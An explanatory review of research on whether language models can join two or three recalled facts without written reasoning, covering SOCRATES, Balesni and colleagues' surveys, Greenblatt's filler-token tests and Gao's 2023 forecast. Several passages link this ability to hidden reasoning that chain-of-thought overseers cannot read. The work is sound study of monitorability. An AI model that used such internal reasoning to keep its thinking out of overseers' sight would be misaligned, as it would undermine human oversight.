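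The mix can reverse the order of two models. Models C and D are invented, and the table leaves out the other 91 questions.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Country questions joined correctly | 80% | 20% |
| Year questions joined correctly | 4% | 6% |
| Average in the SOCRATES mix | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Average with equal numbers of each | 42% | 13% |

Model C combines the two facts in four times as many country questions as model D, but it scores lower on the SOCRATES mix of questions because it is two points behind on year questions.

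Real scores show the same effect. The instruction-trained version of GPT-3 answered 45.4% of Compositional Celebrities correctly, a set in which most categories use a birthplace. If it scored 84.6% on all country questions, as it did on those about internet domains, and 1.2% on all year questions, as it did on those about literature laureates, it would average about 3% on the SOCRATES mix. A drop from 45% for a 2022 model to 8% for a 2024 model would therefore mostly reflect the change from birthplace questions in Compositional Celebrities to birth-year questions in SOCRATES, rather than a decline in models' ability to join facts.

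Learning more facts can also lower the average, because the score covers only the pairs a model knows. Suppose a small model knows the facts for 100 country questions and 1,000 year questions, and a larger one knows them for 160 and 6,000. If both join 80% of the country pairs and 6% of the year pairs, the small model averages 12.7% and the larger one 7.9%. The larger model does as well on each type of question, but year questions make up a larger share of the pairs it knows.

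Scores by bridge type avoid these problems, though the country score is imprecise. On 166 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about three percentage points, or four if a model knows the facts for only 100 of them. Many of the questions also share a country or a relation, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A five-point gap between two models on country questions is weak evidence that one is better. The year score has a standard error of only about 0.3 points, but it is so close to zero that it can't distinguish a model that is nearly able to join such facts from one that is far from able to.

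### Nine models in 2024, eighteen in 2025

The other survey appeared in the same month in *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), a paper mainly about training models on invented facts. The survey tested nine commercial and open models on real facts, using the Wikidata questions that Biran and colleagues had assembled. The paper's title refers to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B.

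For each model, the researchers drew 1,500 questions at random from a pool of 71,569. They asked the model to answer with a single noun phrase and no reasoning, and separately to answer step by step. They kept only questions whose single-hop facts the model knew, and dropped any that it could answer with either the first entity or the first relation removed. GPT-4o graded the answers.

All nine models, including the strongest, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did considerably better with chain of thought. Balesni and colleagues also sorted the questions into roughly 100 categories, such as the founder of a performer's record label. Without chain of thought, the models got every question wrong in more than half of the categories, whereas with it they got at least some right in most. The researchers concluded that answering two-hop questions without written reasoning is not a general ability, and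 speculated that models succeed mainly when the two facts already appeared together in training documents.

The zeros are weaker evidence of uneven success than they look, because many of the categories must have been small. If the 1,500 questions were spread evenly, each category would have 15, before the removal of unknown facts and guesses. A model with a true success rate of 10% would get all of 10 questions wrong about 35% of the time. Chain of thought would leave fewer zeros because it raises accuracy, even if success were equally uneven in both conditions. But small categories probably don't explain all the zeros. If a model correctly combined 20% of the fact pairs it knew in every category, more than half of the categories would come out at zero only if they had about three questions each. Success probably does vary a lot between categories, as in SOCRATES, but the share of categories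 at zero is a poor measure of how much.

The September 2025 revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, doubled the number of models and kept the same questions, filters and instructions.

| Family | Tested in 2024 | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 Haiku, 3 Sonnet, 3 Opus | 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet |
| GPT | 3.5 Turbo, 4o mini, 4o | 4.1 nano, 4.1 mini, 4.1, 4.5 preview |
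| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | none |
| Qwen 2.5 | none | 7B, 72B |

Balesni and colleagues give the number of models as 19 in the text and mention the Claude 4 family, but their list of versions has these 18 and no Claude 4. They show each model's accuracy in a bar chart, without a table of numbers. They left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series because a tester can't always stop them from reasoning.

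The paper describes the chart as showing a gap between answers with and without chain of thought that "may be reducing with model scale". Its summary is more cautious, calling it unclear how the ability scales with size. Both the suggestion and the caution seem justified. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so only the five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models can be compared directly by size. Among the others, the models that look bigger are often newer too, and newer models differ in their training data and in many other ways.

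This confusion matters less for comparing generations, because the chart includes successive versions of similar products, such as Claude 3, 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The questions and instructions stayed the same, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons of its period. But it covers only versions dated from January 2024 to April 2025.

The scoring may still put newer models at a disadvantage, both because each model faces a different set of known facts and because the marking instructions treat the stored answer as correct even if it is wrong or out of date. Some of the most common questions ask for a country's head of state, and a model that names a more recent one would be marked wrong. The effect is limited because the model would usually miss the single-hop question too, which removes the two-hop question from its score.

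The survey's questions also differ considerably from those in SOCRATES. None of the survey's 20 most common question types has a year as the bridge entity. Seven have a country, as in the currency of the country where someone holds citizenship, and the rest have companies, record labels, employers, films and relatives. A model could therefore improve a great deal on these questions and still score 6% on questions where the bridge entity is a year.

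### How much of the success is memorised

Balesni and colleagues do not treat their chart as a measure of reasoning, because they warn that models could have memorised the answers to two-hop questions from their training documents. They read earlier work, including SOCRATES, as showing that memorisation "largely (but not fully)" explains why models succeed without chain of thought. They add that filtering documents on the scale of a full training set is too difficult to allow strong conclusions about memorisation.

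Different screens detect different things. Biran and colleagues' blanked prompts removed only 10% to 14% of their questions, while Yang and colleagues estimated 85% for an earlier set. The figures may be compatible, because the blanked prompts catch questions that a model demonstrably can answer without seeing the whole question, while the larger figure counts questions where a shortcut was available, whether or not a model took it. The larger figure may overstate memorisation, since a model may have read a page that mentions both Frida Kahlo and +52 without remembering the connection. Blanked prompts may understate it, since they miss any two-hop answer that a model has memorised but produces only when it sees the complete question. The true share of memorised answers could be anywhere between the two figures, and perhaps outside that range for a particular model.

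A search of 4.8 billion documents can miss shortcuts too. Companies may have trained on books, licensed archives or machine-written text that the collection doesn't contain, and models released after it was compiled have seen newer text. A search for names can also miss documents that use a nickname, a translated name or just "she". Some shortcuts may not appear in any single document. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) presents evidence of widespread "shortcut-like memorization" in modern language models, even without training on the joined questions. If that is right, removing pairs that appear together doesn't guarantee that the remaining questions are free of shortcuts.

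Of the two main SOCRATES results, these worries cast much more doubt on the score for years than on the score for countries. Memorised links alone could explain the 80% score on countries only if the text missing from the search connected most of the pairs that 4.8 billion documents never mention together. That seems unlikely. A more plausible reason the score could be too high is that the model guessed countries from people's names. On years, the model could score 6% without joining any facts if undetected text linked the first and last entities in only 6% of the questions and the model had memorised those links. The result is evidence that models of 2024 could rarely join facts in questions involving years, but it is not good evidence that they could sometimes do so.

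Strict screening can also leave questions that are unusually hard. Almost nobody has had a reason to connect pairs that never appear together in billions of documents. Many will involve obscure people, whose birth years a model may recall correctly but with little confidence, and GPT-3 joined facts less often when it was less confident of them. The guessing test removes more correct answers, some of which were probably genuine. A low score on SOCRATES therefore doesn't imply an equally low score on the two-hop questions people ask.

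Which kind of question set is better depends on what a tester wants to know. Strict screening is better for testing whether a model can join facts at all, since even a few clear successes on such questions are evidence that it can. Screening matters less for estimating how often a model will succeed without written reasoning in ordinary use, because a memorised answer also leaves an overseer no reasoning to read. For comparisons across generations, using the same kind of set throughout matters more than which kind is used, provided that newer models haven't trained on the questions or on pages that discuss them.

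### Newer models

There is no known rerun of SOCRATES on the models of 2025 and 2026, and the revised survey by Balesni and colleagues stops at April 2025. A rerun would take little work because the questions are public. It would need to report countries and years separately, and to repeat the search for shared documents with text published since 2024. The year questions would be the most informative. The starting point there is 6%, and with nearly 7,000 questions, even a rise to 10% would be far larger than random variation could explain. On countries, the best models of 2024 had less than 20 points left to gain.

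Studies of later models used new questions instead. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* first describes earlier performance as limited "aside from spurious successes (from memorization and shortcuts)". That is fair for the year questions but rather harsh for the country questions, on which the best models of 2024 succeeded most of the time under the strictest screening anyone had tried.

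## One question set run on models from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote one of these new question sets and ran it on several generations of models. He published the results on January 1, 2026, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. The oldest model named in the results, OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, while the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, answered 60%.

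### How a number links the two facts

One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year you get by adding 1900 to the number of representatives Texas has in the US House. Texas has 38, which gives 1938, and Enrico Fermi won the prize that year. The bridge entity is the number 38. Adding 1900 only means writing "19" in front of it, and Greenblatt doesn't count that as a hop. A three-hop version asks on what day of the month the winner was born. Fermi was born on September 29, so the answer is 29.

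A program assembled the questions from templates:

- The starting number can be an element's atomic number, a person's age at death, or the number of seats a US state has in Congress or in its own legislature. It can also come from trivia, such as how many plays Shakespeare wrote.
- The number then picks out an element (by atomic number), a US state (by the order in which the states joined the union), or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. The awards are four of the Nobel Prizes, the four acting Oscars and Miss America.
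- A further hop can go from the state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from the winner to their year or day of birth.

Some two-hop questions start from a stated number. One asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union, so the bridge entity is West Virginia.

Numbers are useful links because they connect otherwise unrelated facts. Hardly anyone has had reason to mention Fermi together with the size of the Texas delegation, so a model is unlikely to have memorised a direct link between them. Greenblatt relied on this and did not check it with a search of training text like the one used for SOCRATES. The set also avoids phrases that nearly name the bridge entity. "The 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

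To limit guessing, Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. For example, always naming the same state would be right about 2% of the time, and always naming the same day of the month about 3%. Greenblatt applied the same rule to the intermediate numbers in the chain. Claude 3.5 Haiku served as a check, since it is a small model that is presumably decent at guessing, and it scored very low on the two-hop questions.

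### Two-hop scores by model

The study's text gives exact two-hop scores for three models, and a bar chart covers more models. The main scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with filler tokens after the question, in the form of a count from 1 to 300.

| Model | Release | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, main score | Three-hop, main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not stated | 9.7% | 3.9% |
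| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 17% | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 46% | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4's three-hop score could be the result of guessing, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's 60% is well below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the whole set correctly when Greenblatt let it reason in writing, and its remaining errors looked like real mistakes by the model, not faults in the questions. The scores in the middle of the table are therefore far from both chance and the ceiling, unlike scores on the SOCRATES year questions.

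The three models come from three companies, so the table doesn't show any one developer's progress. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, six months after Opus 4, but scored lower than Opus 4's 31%.

### What filler tokens and repeated questions do

Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. On three-hop questions, it raised Gemini's accuracy from 18% to 34%, but Opus 4's only from 5% to 7%. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. For the models other than Gemini, two-hop accuracy rose smoothly as Greenblatt added more filler or more copies of the question.

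It isn't obvious why text with no content should help. Filler adds no layers, so if a model finds "38" in too late a layer to look up the physics prize, 300 more tokens won't fix that. But the extra tokens could let it do more work in parallel, such as recalling several physics laureates at some token positions while it works out the Texas number at others. Repeating the question may also help because a model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so it can't interpret the first words of the question in light of the last ones until it reads a second copy.

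Models did not always benefit from filler. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman summarised earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly. They warned that this result might not hold for larger models, and later tests showed that it did not. Greenblatt's December 2025 mathematics experiment, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models from several years on fairly easy competition problems. GPT-4 scored 16.6% without filler and 16.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opus 4 rose from 37% to 44% and Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. The first model to show a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, which rose from 19% to 22% when the problem appeared five times.

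A reader of that experiment raised a reasonable doubt. The prompt told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", and perhaps the model simply tried harder on being told so. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5:

| Prompt | Score on the mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no description | 50.4% |
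| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Described as extra space, but no filler | 45.8% |

Almost all of the difference comes from the filler itself rather than the description. The type of filler hardly matters, since rows of dots and 300 words of "lorem ipsum" dummy text did about as well as counting. This check used mathematics problems, but there is no particular reason to think two-hop questions behave differently.

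### Reading the bridge entity at the filler tokens

Google and Anthropic don't give outsiders access to the internals of Gemini or Claude, so outside researchers can't examine what those models compute at the filler tokens. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) instead studied two large open models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their four tasks is a two-hop question about spelling, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana (Chandigarh, so "h"). On 637 of these questions, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Filler placed before the question didn't help on any of the four tasks, which makes sense if the model uses filler to work on a question it has already read.

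They then converted the hidden states at the filler tokens into probabilities for words, much as Yang and colleagues had done with Llama 2, and summed these across layers and tokens. When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity was one of the two highest-ranked words 67% of the time for DeepSeek and 62% for Kimi. Another language model, given the top 50 candidates but not the question, identified the bridge entity in its first two guesses more than 90% of the time.

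Even if the bridge entity can be read at the filler tokens, the model might not use it to answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues transplanted what the model had stored at the filler tokens from one question to another. For sums such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, they paired questions that added the same number to different recalled facts. After the transplant, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the model uses the content of the filler tokens, though that content usually doesn't determine the answer alone. The reported transplants cover sums and systems of equations, not the spelling questions. For two-hop recall, the evidence shows that the bridge entity is present at the filler tokens and that accuracy goes up, but the causal link between them is inferred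 from related tasks.

The team also compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. With a chain of thought, each intermediate value became readable just before the model wrote it. With filler, the values were spread over many tokens but appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered without filler. This supports the view that filler gives a model more room within a single pass rather than letting it reason step by step without writing. The comparison comes from one task, and Brauer and colleagues present it as a visual impression rather than a measurement.

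Not all large models benefit, even now. The 480-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 gained four points on the spelling questions and nothing on the sums.

### Is each model's best prompt a fair comparison?

Greenblatt's chart shows each model's best score from three prompts: the question alone, the question with filler up to 300, or the question repeated five times. Taking the best of three scores overstates performance on average, because it favors scores raised by chance. If a model's long-run score were 30% on each prompt and the test had 500 questions, the standard error would be about two points, and the best of three independent scores would be about 1.7 points too high. The real bias would be smaller because all three prompts use the same questions and their scores tend to be correlated, and it is negligible compared with a rise from 9.7% to 60%.

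Another difficulty is that the best-prompt score combines two abilities, joining facts in a single pass and using filler tokens. GPT-4 seems to lack the second ability entirely, judging by the mathematics results, while Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro have it. Whether to count it depends on what the score is for. One reader assumed that the 60% was Gemini's score without filler, and was surprised to learn that it included filler. Greenblatt replied that a model that reads some fixed text and then answers is still answering in a single forward pass, in the usual sense of the term. Greenblatt also considers the score with filler more relevant to the risk of hidden reasoning, because in practice a model will normally have some tokens it can use this way.

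The figures with filler seem right for someone who wants to know what a model could work out without written reasoning. The lower figures, without filler, are better for comparisons with earlier studies, since neither SOCRATES nor the surveys by Balesni and colleagues used it. The ranking is the same either way. Gemini leads Opus 4 by 29 points with or without filler, and even without it Opus 4 gets 17%, against 9.7% for GPT-4. But the improvement since GPT-4 looks larger with filler, since Opus 4 scores about three times as high as GPT-4 with it and less than twice as high without it.

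### Why Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5

The reversal between the two Claude models is the result that conflicts most with the expectation that two-hop accuracy rises with each release. In the December experiment, Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4 on the competition problems, with and without filler, and on pure arithmetic, so the reversal isn't due to the newer model being worse in general at answering without written reasoning.

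Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single-hop questions right when Greenblatt asked it each one separately. At that rate, it knows both facts for at least 99% of the two-hop questions, yet it answered fewer than 31% of those correctly. Its compositionality gap on this set is therefore at least 69%. Excluding lucky guesses would make the gap larger.

Greenblatt then gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop so that it didn't have to recall the facts from memory. Each table listed every possible entry, such as all the physics laureates by year, and the model could find each step by matching text in the prompt. It still had to answer immediately. With the question and tables repeated, it got every two-hop and three-hop question right, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

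This separates following a chain of look-ups from recalling the facts in it. When the facts are in the prompt, Opus 4.5 can follow a three-step chain without error, and usually a four-step one. It can also recall nearly every fact when asked for one at a time, but it fails when it has to recall the second fact using a bridge entity it has only just found. This resembles the explanation Biran and colleagues tested on Llama models, that the first hop finishes too late for the layers that store the second fact. A model can probably look up facts in the prompt at many layers, so layer order would matter much less when the facts come in a table.

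The control doesn't prove that account, though. Matching text is easier than recalling a fact, whatever the layers are doing. With several copies of the tables in the prompt, the model can also mark useful entries as it reads, spreading the work over thousands of tokens. Greenblatt ran the control only on Opus 4.5, which was cheaper than Opus 4 and allowed more requests, so the two Claude models can't be compared on the tables.

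One reader suggested that Opus 4.5 may have done worse than Opus 4 because it is a smaller model, noting that it costs a third as much to use. This is plausible, though prices also fall for other reasons, such as cheaper computing. Improved training could make a smaller model better at mathematics even if it holds its facts less firmly. Confidence in the single facts mattered for GPT-3, and Opus 4.5's score of 99.7% does not show how confident it was. One test would be to compare how much probability each model gives to the right answer on the single-hop questions. If Opus 4 is clearly more confident of the same facts, memory would explain most of the reversal.

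Whatever the cause, two-hop accuracy evidently doesn't always improve when other abilities do. A developer's newer model can be better than its predecessor at mathematics, including mathematics done without written reasoning, but worse at combining two facts it knows.

### How much of the rise is knowledge

The 99.7% applies only to Opus 4.5. There is no such check for GPT-4, an older model that may lack facts such as the number of seats in the lower house of Delaware's legislature or the name of Miss America in 1925. Some of its wrong answers will come from a missing fact rather than a failure to combine two facts.

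If GPT-4 can recall 80% of the single-hop facts, and recalling one fact in a pair is independent of recalling the other, it can recall both facts for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. Its 9.7% accuracy would then mean that it combined the two facts correctly in about 15% of those.

| Share of single facts GPT-4 knows | Share of pairs it knows | Share of known pairs it joined |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% |
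| 80% | 64% | 15% |
| 60% | 36% | 27% |
| 40% | 16% | 61% |

If missing facts explained the whole gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4 would have to know only about 40% of the single facts. That is hard to believe, because the set relies heavily on atomic numbers, Nobel laureates and the order in which states joined the union. A guess of 70% or more seems safer, which would mean GPT-4 correctly answered between 10% and 20% of the questions where it knew both facts, including lucky guesses. Gemini's rate on such questions must be at least 60%, the figure if it knows every fact. The rise from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro is therefore much too large for missing facts to explain. The evidence that Opus 4 joins facts better than GPT-4 is weaker, especially without filler. If GPT-4 knew only three quarters of the single facts, it correctly answered about 17% of the questions where it knew both, the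 same as Opus 4's overall score when given the question alone.

Models also know some facts better than others, and the ranking of the newer models depends on how well known the facts are. Greenblatt made a second set of two-hop questions from facts that seemed better known. It leaves out seats in state legislatures and keeps only questions whose answer is an element or a state, which excludes all the questions about award winners, mottos and flowers.

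| With filler to 300 | Full set | Better-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 53% |

Gemini 3 Pro was 29 points ahead of Opus 4 on the full set, but the two models were level on the better-known facts. Opus 4 did much better on these, as expected with easier facts, while Gemini did slightly worse. Greenblatt suggests this may be because Gemini's behaviour under this test is erratic and changing the questions also changed the solved examples in its prompt. But Greenblatt favours, with low confidence, the explanation that Gemini is much better than other models at recalling obscure facts about award winners, which does not help once the award questions are removed.

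If that is right, Gemini leads Opus 4 on the full set mostly because it recalls one body of facts unusually well, rather than because it is better at joining facts in general. This is still an improvement, since a model must recall the laureate at the right moment to answer, but it wouldn't necessarily carry over to other subjects, such as record labels. Greenblatt gives no score for GPT-4 on the better-known facts. That would be the most useful number to add, because GPT-4 surely knows most of the periodic table, and missing knowledge could hardly explain a low score there.

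### Gemini's reasoning could only be suppressed

Reasoning can't be turned off in Gemini 3 Pro, so Greenblatt sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and prefilled the replies. The prompt also included twenty solved examples with immediate answers, twice the usual number, because this made Gemini reason much less often. Greenblatt capped replies at 20 tokens and marked a reply wrong if it came with any reasoning.

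Gemini may sometimes have reasoned before answering without OpenRouter returning the reasoning. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Raising the limit on reply length did not substantially change the scores, though it should have raised them if the model was doing hidden reasoning.

The four-hop scores are better evidence on whether hidden reasoning raised Gemini's two-hop score. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 got more than 95% of the four-hop questions right, and Gemini would presumably do about as well. If Gemini had used hidden reasoning in 20% of its replies, it should have scored nearly 20% on four hops. It scored at or near chance, which is below 5%, so hidden reasoning can't have affected more than about one reply in twenty. If the rate was the same on two-hop questions, Gemini's score there without hidden reasoning would be about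 58% instead of 60%. Gemini might have reasoned more often on questions where a few tokens are enough, but it would have had to do so far more often to change this estimate much.

The workaround can also understate Gemini's ability. Gemini doesn't normally receive prompts that start its reply for it, and every reply with reasoning counts as wrong even if the model could have answered directly. In the December experiment, for example, filler counting to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%. Greenblatt reports that some amounts of filler and repetition make Gemini reason much more often, which would explain the drop.

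This casts some doubt on the size of Gemini's gain from filler. If filler made Gemini reason less often on two-hop questions, part of the rise from 46% to 60% would come from fewer disqualified replies rather than extra computation. Counting the disqualified replies under each prompt would show whether this happened. Opus 4's reasoning can be switched off, so its gain from 17% to 31% is better evidence that filler helps models join facts.

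### A small number of templates

Greenblatt acknowledges that the questions, though numerous, aren't very diverse. They draw on the same few lists: the elements, the fifty states and nine awards. A model that recalls one list especially well gains on every question that uses it, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

The examples in the study give an idea of how much the template matters. Greenblatt lists ten three-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro got right and ten that it got wrong, and sees no strong pattern in them. Sorting them by template does suggest one:

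| Template used in the three-hop question | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel winner, by year | 4 | 0 |
| Oscar winner, by year of the film | 4 | 1 |
| Oscar winner, by number of the ceremony | 0 | 4 |
| US state, then its motto, flower or counties | 2 | 5 |

The pattern deserves some suspicion because it was found by searching through only twenty examples. Gemini also got only about a third of all three-hop questions right, so a list with equal numbers of right and wrong answers overstates its accuracy. Still, the difference between the two ways of asking about Oscars is striking. Both require the same winner, but people usually list winners by year, so a model given "the 46th Academy Awards" may first have to convert the number to a year, an extra hop that the scoring doesn't count. The pattern also fits Greenblatt's guess that Gemini's strength lies in award winners.

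The Nobel questions are the ones in this set most like the year questions in SOCRATES, on which the best models of 2024 scored about 6%. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered all four of the listed Nobel questions, which had three hops. That looks like a very large improvement on the type of question that earlier models found hardest. But the first hop is easier in Greenblatt's questions, where the model gets the year from an atomic number or the size of a state's delegation. In SOCRATES it has to recall the birth year of someone who may be obscure. Running Gemini 3 Pro on the SOCRATES year questions would show how much of the improvement remains when the first fact is harder to recall.

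## Questions written by hand: a 2023 forecast and a test of GPT-6 Astra

A program assembled Greenblatt's main question set from templates, but two other tests started from questions written by hand. The first goes back to January 2023, when the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. The second is Subramani's September 2026 comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

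### Gao's two questions

Gao turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on future events. Gao's *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought* (2023) covers the easier one, in which a model has to add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. In the harder one, it has to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gao asked users not to post the answer to the uranium question, because a model might learn it from the page.

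The rules required the model to be recognisable as a transformer, the standard design for language models. It could not write any working, even something as short as "X + Y = answer". Its developer could not have trained it specifically on questions of this type, and the tester could not put solved examples of them in the prompt. The answer had to be generated at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always choose its most probable next token.

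Gao cared less about uranium and Euler than about whether models can combine simple facts in general. When a user named Peter Barnett reported that an early version of Google's Gemini got the sum right, and did so again with gold and Einstein, Gao tried about three other pairs of facts and found one where the answer was not even close. Gao then explained what would count as success. A model should combine facts about as reliably as its accuracy on the separate steps allows:

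$$P(\text{sum correct}) \approx P(\text{facts correct}) \times P(\text{addition correct}).$$

A model that is 99% reliable at both should get about 98% of the sums right. Gao would have accepted 96%, but thought that 70% would mean something was wrong.

### What Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered

Greenblatt put both questions to several models and published the results in January 2026, together with results on 300 similar questions of each kind. The 300 sums combine atomic numbers, ages at death and trivia such as the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. The 300 element-name questions use the same facts except for atomic numbers.

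| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's sum | 128 of 128 | 128 of 128 |
| 300 similar sums | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Gao's element name | 0 of 128 | 80% |
| 300 similar element names | 7.3% | 36.0% |

On the larger sets, the prompts for Opus 4.5 repeated each question five times, and those for Gemini added filler that counted to 300. Gemini answered Gao's harder question correctly 80% of the time with filler, but only 20% without it. Claude Opus 4, like its successor, got that question wrong all 128 times.

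The score of 128 out of 128 comes from one question. Greenblatt pointed out on Gao's page that a model tends to give the same answer every time, so its success rate on a single question isn't very interesting. The 300 similar questions are much better evidence of what the models can do. The standard error on the sums is about two percentage points for each model, so Gemini's three-point lead there could be chance, but its lead on element names is too large to be chance.

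One user wondered whether Opus 4.5 did better on Gao's sum than on similar ones because it had trained on the question. That is possible, since the page had been public for almost three years. But a model that gets 86% of such questions right will usually get any particular one right, so training on the question isn't needed to explain the result. Nor is it needed to explain why Gemini got 80% on the harder question and 36% on similar ones, because the number of faces on a cube, six, is unusually small and easy to add.

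### Recalling facts side by side and one after another

Gao's first question doesn't fit the definition of a two-hop question, because recalling Euler's age at death doesn't require knowing uranium's atomic number. A model can look up both facts in the same layers and add them in later ones, so it needs only enough layers for one recall and one addition.

The harder question requires another recall after the initial recall and addition, because the model needs the sum to determine which element to look up. The sum serves as the bridge entity. The model may compute it too late to use in the second recall, the obstacle that Biran and colleagues studied in Llama models.

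The scores give a rough idea of how much accuracy the models lose when they have to recall one more fact. These models can easily name an element from its atomic number when that is all they are asked to do. If Opus 4.5 could use every sum it worked out, it would name the right element about as often as it gets the sums right, roughly 86% of the time. It scored 7.3%, about a twelfth of that. Gemini's sums would have allowed 89%, and it scored 36.0%, about two fifths of that. These ratios are approximate because the two sets don't contain the same pairs of facts. Still, the addition should, if anything, be easier in the element-name set, which leaves out atomic numbers and uses only sums small enough to match an element.

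A user on Gao's page suggested that models were failing because three-digit addition is hard for them. Another replied that models add such numbers very well when the prompt supplies them. The difficulty seems to lie in combining the addition with facts the model must recall, rather than in the addition itself.

Greenblatt tentatively attributed Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the Claude models on his main question set to Gemini being unusually good at recalling award winners. But the element-name questions contain no award winners, and Gemini still scored almost five times as high on them as Opus 4.5. Knowledge of awards therefore can't be the whole reason for Gemini's lead over Opus 4.5 on the main set. It could still explain much of the lead over Opus 4, which did better than Opus 4.5 on that set.

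The models also had trouble recalling several independent facts at once. Greenblatt tested sums of up to ten facts, such as the number of nocturnes Chopin composed plus two people's ages at death and the atomic number of ruthenium. Greenblatt had expected about 50% accuracy on sums of five facts, but the models did worse. They still did better on sums than on chains with the same number of facts.

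The wrong answers were often close. On sums of six facts, where the typical total was about 288, Gemini 3 Pro's answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time. On sums of three or four facts, it tended to answer too low, perhaps because it sometimes left one out. A close answer still scores zero, even if the model recalled most of the facts and added them almost correctly.

If a model's sum is off by one, it will look up the neighbouring element and give a completely different name. Some of the failures on the element-name questions could therefore come from sums that were nearly right. Counting how many of the wrong answers were neighbours of the correct element in the periodic table would test this. If most were, the models were making the last hop successfully from a slightly wrong number, and the ratios above would overstate how often they fail at that hop.

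### The outcome of the forecast

Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes. This is hard to dispute for the uranium question as written, because Opus 4.5 answered it correctly every time without solved examples or repetition of the question. Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 also answered it correctly every time, but only with ten solved examples or the question repeated five times, and Gao's rules don't allow solved examples.

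The ban on examples turns out to matter little to Opus 4.5 on the 300 similar sums, provided the prompt repeats the question:

| Prompt for Opus 4.5 | Score on 300 similar sums |
|---|---|
| Question once, no examples | 64.7% |
| Question five times, no examples | 84.7% |
| Question five times, ten examples | 85.7% |

Gao allowed most kinds of prompting but kept the right to reject any that made the task trivial. Gao would be unlikely to reject repetition, because it gives the model no new information.

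The case for the harder question depends entirely on Gemini 3 Pro. The prompting is more of a problem here because Greenblatt's prompts for Gemini always included twenty solved examples, which Gao's rules probably don't permit, as Greenblatt acknowledged. For this question, a longer opening to Gemini's reply also kept it from reasoning, so the result doesn't depend on the examples.

Temperature was a second difficulty. At temperature zero, which the rules require, Gemini always reasoned when given Greenblatt's usual prompt, and that invalidated the answer. At a temperature of 0.3, with replies discarded until one came without reasoning, it was right eight times out of eight. That is what its 80% at temperature 1 would predict. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 raises each answer's probability to the power 1/0.3 and then rescales. An answer at 80% with a single rival at 20% rises to about 99%:

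$$\frac{0.8^{1/0.3}}{0.8^{1/0.3} + 0.2^{1/0.3}} \approx 0.99.$$

An answer with an 80% probability is the most probable answer, which is the one a model gives at temperature zero. A version of Gemini that could be prevented from reasoning would therefore almost certainly pass at that temperature.

The prediction did better, however, by the standard Gao gave in the comments. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of single-hop questions correctly in Greenblatt's main study, which drew on much the same facts. It should therefore get about 99% of the sums right, unless it often adds two small numbers wrongly, but it got 85.7%. Someone who tried three new pairs of facts, as Gao once did with Gemini, would have about a 37% chance of finding at least one failure. Gao was willing to accept 96% accuracy, at which that chance would be about 12%.

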